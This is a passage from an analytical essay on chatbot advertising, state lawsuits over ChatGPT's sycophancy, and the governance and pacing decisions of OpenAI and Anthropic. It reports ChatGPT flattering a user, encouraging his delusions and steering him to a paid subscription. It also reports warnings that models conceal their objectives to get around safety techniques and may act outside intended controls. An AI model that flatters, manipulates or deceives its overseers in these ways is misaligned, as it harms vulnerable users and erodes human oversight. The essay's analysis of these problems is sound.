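Advertising gives a developer a customer other than the user. OpenAI and Microsoft say that advertisements should be separate from a chatbot's ordinary answers and not influence them, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026). Labels may not be enough, because people can miss a sponsored recommendation inside an answer even when the chatbot discloses it. U.S. Senator Edward Markey has questioned seven AI companies about their safeguards and proposed banning chatbot advertising to minors.

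Banning all advertising could also hurt users. In the economic model in *Monetizing Intelligence*, advertising makes answers worse but also helps pay for improving them. Limiting advertising reduces this damage but gives the company less reason to invest in quality, so the best limit depends on which effect is larger.

Some designs don't count the benefit to users. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) proposes placing advertisements inside answers in a way that maximises "social welfare", which it defines as the benefit to advertisers plus the benefit to the platform. The method is designed to make the advertisements relevant and less disruptive, but a system could score well on this measure and still leave users worse off, much as SF Fitness's phone menu did while meeting both of its targets.

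*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models and found that users can defend themselves by adding a short request to their question. The request removed the bias towards sponsored products in every model, but this defence did not cover harmful products. Most people will not know to add it, so advertisers could still profit from them, as printer companies do from buyers who ignore the price of ink.

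### The lawsuits against OpenAI

American states have accused OpenAI of making ChatGPT agreeable for profit. Florida sued first, in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to affirm users and prolong conversations because this brings in more training data and paying subscribers. One of its examples is Allan Brooks, who spent weeks on an imaginary mathematical breakthrough with ChatGPT's encouragement. Florida says ChatGPT told him he needed a paid subscription to continue the work, and he bought one. A former OpenAI safety researcher found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86 per cent of its messages and flattered him in 91 per cent.

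Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October. Their main allegation is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. California sued in November, alleging deceptive safety claims and dangerous models, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

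*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by citing its "industry-leading age-specific protections" and conceding that no system is perfect. The company has denied wrongdoing in similar earlier cases, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. In August it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all of the states' allegations may concern events before that release. The states doubt that the current version is any safer.

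Florida calls the sycophancy "purposeful", while OpenAI describes the April update as a mistake. Both could be partly right if managers wanted people to return more often and did not ask why they did. Internal records could show what the managers knew, as they did at Amazon. New York has subpoenaed OpenAI's documents on user engagement and retention, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*.

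### Whether markets give customers what they want

Some people who study AI risk expect market pressure to improve AI models. A company that ignores its customers usually loses them to competitors, and laws restrict what it can sell. Both pressures already shape commercial chatbots, and these researchers expect them to shape more capable models too. Customers and regulators would then influence an AI's values more than its developers' personal morals would. On this view, people who want better AI should work on market rules and institutions rather than worry about who runs each company.

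This argument assumes that developers can make a model do what they intend. It is also weaker if a few companies dominate the market, because customers who dislike one assistant would then have few others to choose from. Such dominance is likely, since training the best models is expensive.

Some evidence suggests that customers punish bad models. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, after seeing how people used it and what they said about it. People who read the most coercive farewells said they would be more likely to leave. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found users who no longer trusted ChatGPT's opinion of their work because it praised everything. But only about 1.3 per cent of the discussions it examined mentioned this loss of trust, and other users valued the validation, some for their mental health. Punishment probably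 works best when customers can check the result. A programmer soon finds out if code doesn't run, but someone who asks whether to leave their partner may never know if the advice was good.

So markets can give people what they choose now but would not endorse later. A thumbs-up records how someone feels seconds after reading an answer. A return visit the next day doesn't show whether they are glad they came back. Even a renewed subscription is poor evidence, since so many people forget to cancel. In Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, most people chose sycophantic AI even though it harmed their social lives, so a developer that looked only at their choices would have made its model more sycophantic.

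Developers could instead ask users a month later whether the advice had helped, and reward the model for that. This would be slower and more expensive than counting thumbs-up ratings, and people may defend advice they have already followed. Their standards may also change as they use the model. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques et al., 2026) describes doctors who learn to read scans with an AI's help and then confirm its suggestions, while the AI learns from their confirmations. Similarly, someone who has used an agreeable assistant for a year might come to judge advice by whether it agrees with them.

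## Who can change an AI developer's course

When training makes a model flatter people, the company that built it can notice and change the training, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But some critics doubt that AI developers are free to act on what they notice. Training the best models takes vast amounts of money, investors want a return on it, and a company that slows down falls behind its rivals. These critics argue that if a developer cannot control its own course, it cannot fully control its models.

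The argument doesn't distinguish between control over how a model behaves, control over whether the company trains or releases it, and control over how fast the whole industry moves. A company can have one of these without the others. It might know how to make a model honest but release it too early, or it might hold back a dangerous model only for a rival to release a similar one a month later.

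### Do only profit maximisers stay at the frontier?

The boldest version of the argument is that every leading developer has to behave like a profit maximiser, whatever its founders wanted. Only big technology companies and very large investors can pay for the computing power, and they have little reason to fund a company that might shelve a finished model on ethical grounds when they could fund a less scrupulous competitor. If they lose patience, they can give the computing power to another developer, and the researchers will follow. A safety-minded board or policy therefore lasts only until it costs serious money, and outsiders should treat a developer's policy staff as lobbyists. Proponents accept that safe AI is often the better product. They expect safety and profit to conflict mainly when companies are racing or when a law would bind them.

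Anthropic clearly can't stop selling its products for long. It first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts the total raised, including a private sale to suppliers, at between $107 billion and $120 billion. But Anthropic has also signed commitments worth roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion of that falls due within a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $67 billion a year at that rate.

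Anthropic could still survive a pause of some months. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand before the offering, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion of the proceeds. Together, the two sums would cover three and a half years of commitments at the first year's rate, though later payments may be larger.

The premise about investors is weaker, because many of them have bought shares with little or no voting power. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic warned buyers they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote. Amazon and Google, which own about 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the company, hold shares that carry no general vote. Investors competing to buy shares have to accept the terms they are offered.

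Suppliers have more influence through contracts. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Google can tie $30 billion of Anthropic's funding to revenue targets. Zinner cautions that the existence of such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. These rights would matter most if Anthropic ran short of money, when it would also find safety hardest to afford.

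The last premise, that whoever slows down loses ground, is probably true, but it supports a weaker conclusion than its defenders draw. A company in second place can still have customers. The models of market selection by Dutta and Radner, and by Blume and Easley, show that a company needs enough money to survive, which may be well short of the maximum. Competition may be harsher in AI than in most industries, because a company can use a better model to build the next one, so a small lead might grow. Even so, the argument shows only that a leading developer must make a lot of money, which it can do while turning some money down.

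### How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and lost

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a company in 2019 to raise money. On paper, the nonprofit's board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive. The board owed its duty to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity and had no duty to maximise investors' returns. Investors' profits were capped, and OpenAI advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

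On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed the president, Greg Brockman, as chair of the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave almost no details. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. The staff had money at stake because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Many of them also trusted Altman, and the board had given them little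 reason to distrust him.

By the following Wednesday OpenAI had announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. As concessions to the directors, Altman temporarily gave up his board seat and agreed to an investigation. In March 2024 the law firm that carried it out concluded that a breakdown of trust had led to the dismissal, rather than worries about product safety or OpenAI's finances. It also found that Altman's conduct had not required the board to remove him. He then rejoined the board.

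The directors lost without any court overturning the board's decision, because they couldn't make the staff work for them and Microsoft had offered the staff jobs. This supports the view that a developer consists largely of its researchers and computing power, whatever its charter provides.

The episode is weaker evidence that companies put profit ahead of safety. The directors weren't trying to stop the release of a dangerous model, so nobody had to decide whether to give up a model's revenue for safety. They also handled the dismissal badly. Boards can force out well-known founders, as Apple's did with Steve Jobs, and this one might have succeeded if it had explained its reasons and talked to Microsoft and senior staff first.

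### What OpenAI's nonprofit kept in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. It dropped that part in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states. The restructuring, completed that October, removed the cap on investors' profits and made the business a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated social purpose alongside its shareholders' interests.

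The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, and the directors must consider only the mission on questions of safety.

So the Foundation has much the same power as the board that dismissed Altman, and the same weakness, because it still depends on staff who can leave. It also had almost the same members as the company's own board when the restructuring closed, so those directors would have to be willing to overrule themselves. The terms that state officials insisted on may hold up better, because a staff threat to resign doesn't release OpenAI from an agreement with an attorney general.

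### Comparing AI companies with misaligned AI

*Analogies between scaling labs and misaligned superintelligent AI*, a post from early 2024, called the OpenAI crisis a case of "institutional incorrigibility". A corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off. OpenAI's structure gave the board control over the chief executive, but when the board tried to use that control, its own membership changed instead.

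The post makes several other comparisons. AI developers chase money and users, which are imperfect stand-ins for human welfare, so Goodhart's law applies. They seek power by lobbying and raising ever larger sums. They reveal little that would make them look bad. OpenAI quietly removed a ban on military contracts from its policies, which the post likens to an AI that rewrites itself to escape a constraint.

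A Google DeepMind employee, who declared the conflict of interest, replied that one could easily make many of these charges against individual AI safety researchers, who also want money and influence and don't publish everything they think. If the charges apply to everybody, they reveal little about companies in particular. The post's author agreed that the points apply to individuals, but answered that individuals have far less money, talent and power. A slightly wrong goal that does little harm when a weak optimiser pursues it may do a great deal when a strong one does. Another commenter added that some individuals, including Altman, are powerful enough to worry about in the same way.

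This answer is convincing, but it changes the argument. The danger now comes from the companies' power, and their likeness to AI adds little. A very powerful person or government with slightly wrong goals would be dangerous too.

The comparison with incorrigibility also obscures who resisted whom. An incorrigible AI resists people outside it, whereas at OpenAI, employees and investors defeated the board, which was entitled to decide for the company. That looks more like the fruit fly whose chromosomes work against each other than like a single agent protecting its goals. Changing one's own policy on military work also differs from evading someone else's rule. The post acknowledges that the analogy fails at many points, and it does not argue for shutting the companies down.

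### Who can overrule Anthropic's managers

Anthropic's founders designed its structure to resist investors. The company is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares, describes a duty to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

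The duty to balance profit against public benefit mostly permits directors of a public benefit corporation to put the public first, rather than forcing them to. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis said that Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner, because he offered so much more than the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could consider more than the price. But benefit to humanity can't be measured the way profit can, and under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors strike the balance. In the same article, the political scientist Sarah Kreps said the real test will come when public benefit "becomes costly".

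A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, now elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and appoint their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trust started with one of five board seats and was to gain a majority over time.

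Anthropic's trust has the right to choose a majority of the company's directors, but loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four seats was vacant in October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The agreement that governs the trust isn't public. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which looks to him like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

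Anthropic's seven founders hold a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other three directors. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which slows any takeover of the board.

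This protects Anthropic's managers from shareholders far better than most companies' rules do, but it does not protect the trust from the staff. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei and most employees threatened to join a competitor, the directors would face the same problem OpenAI's board faced. The founders can use their freedom from shareholders to speed up AI development as easily as to slow it down, much as Zuckerberg used his to keep spending on virtual reality.

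### Has Anthropic acted against its commercial interests?

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused terms that would have let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, because they would have allowed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes what followed. President Trump said in February that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could significantly harm its reputation and lead customers to delay or drop purchases. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have accepted the government's terms.

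On 30 November, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

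The company's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026), who cites Reuters in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. One morning's trading is weak evidence of whether shareholders would punish a company for a delay. Investors may have judged this delay too short to matter, or liked the better security, since a stolen model is a commercial loss as well as a danger.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. In the discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong reader asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another reader thought an employee would expose such a public deception. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and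 they would be a better check if they can publish what they find.

Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is true some of the time. Even occasional sacrifices are enough to refute the claim that competition leaves a developer no choice, but they give little idea of how large a sacrifice Anthropic would make.

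### How little a delay by one company achieves

Anthropic postponed one training run by six weeks but didn't stop its research. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) considers the delay's effect on the world instead. A model from the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group Lifland belongs to, suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

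Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research how to make AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models with less and less human involvement.

Waiting costs less time than one might expect because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research four times as fast as unaided people would and the new one makes it five times as fast. During a wait, the company loses only the difference between them. Measured in days of work with the new model, the loss is

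length of wait × (1 − old speed/new speed)

For a 14-day wait, the loss is 14 × (1 − 4/5), or 2.8 days. The loss is greater when each model is much better than the last. It repeats with every new model, and each delay also makes later models arrive later.

The AI Futures Project's model includes these effects. Lifland used it to estimate how long the waiting periods would delay two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses it to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

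| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland stresses that his figures are very uncertain. They assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. The figures for the longer wait also assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. But a simpler calculation by the mathematician Olle Häggström gives a similar result. He supposed, optimistically, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and extreme capabilities. Even if all research stopped for 14 days each time, that would add only 84 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much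 Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares the promise to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

If Anthropic delayed its work by six weeks, it might lose half of a three-month lead, which would be a real sacrifice. But the delay could make almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives, because competitors would carry on as before.

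### Why stopping alone can look like a bad bet

Amodei rejects a complete halt as neither feasible nor desirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post explained the reasoning with rough numbers. Suppose Anthropic thinks things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if it builds very advanced AI quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if a competitor does. Carrying on then looks safer than stopping while the competitor continues, even to someone who finds a 20 per cent risk of disaster appalling.

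If the competitor makes the same calculation with the names reversed, both companies carry on, each convinced that it is the safer one, and at least one is wrong. Each would prefer a slowdown that bound both to winning the race if the slowdown offered a 90 per cent chance, but neither can bring it about alone.

The argument against stopping alone depends heavily on a company's belief that it is safer than its rivals. If they were all equally safe, stopping alone would not reduce safety. Every developer has a commercial reason to think well of its own precautions, so which company is safer is a poor question to leave to the developers.

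Amodei also defends staying in the race with what he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Anthropic asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Competition for staff then counteracts the pressure from competition for customers. Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices far from adequate, so he thinks the improvement in practices isn't worth the race to superintelligence.

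### Which kinds of control outside rules could restore

Market pressure is only part of the reason developers lack control over their models' behaviour. It can reward the wrong behaviour and leave less time for testing. The deeper problem is that nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably do what people intend, and a developer with no competitors and unlimited money would still face it. Anthropic warned investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result. It also relies on those models for a growing share of its research, including safety research. A law can require tests and give developers more time, but it can't supply the missing knowledge.

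A company can still decide whether to train or release a model, though holding back has drawbacks for the company. Anthropic has delayed training and, as Lotz notes, paused model launches. But a company that delays a release while using the model internally still faces risks from it. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors that misaligned models in internal use could undermine its research, introduce vulnerabilities into its systems or into the training of later models, or operate outside its intended controls.

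Outside rules can strengthen this kind of control because if every developer has to pass the same tests, a company that waits for the results doesn't fall behind one that would have skipped them. Amodei proposes mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, and a government power to block both releases and dangerous internal training. He also wants to let states set stricter rules in most areas and to keep companies liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they have followed the rules. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models but expects disputes over how to use it, because the science of measuring these risks is still poor. Governments can act fast when they want to. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*.

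Market pressure most limits control over the industry's pace, because no single company has much of that control. Tom Davidson expected that only a few people would have to agree to slow down, and in September 2026 several of them did. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed within a day of Amodei's first essay calling for a slowdown. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had come out against a slowdown two days earlier. Agreeing in public is easy, though, and rivals who privately agree to hold back their products may break competition law, as a cartel does. They need a government to make the agreement legal and enforce it, much as the American limits on leaded petrol bound every refiner at once.

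A national law would bind only the companies under its jurisdiction. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Gould and Bostock note that he has also argued that pacing could greatly reduce the risk if it provided "even an extra year or two". Because the lead is shorter than that, his plan also relies on restricting exports of advanced chips to slow Chinese developers, while seeking cooperation with China on safety.

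Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to build superintelligent AI safely, far longer than any American lead could last. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing. So the two men disagree mainly about how long the safety research will take. American law and export controls might provide a year or two for it, but only an agreement that includes China could provide much more.
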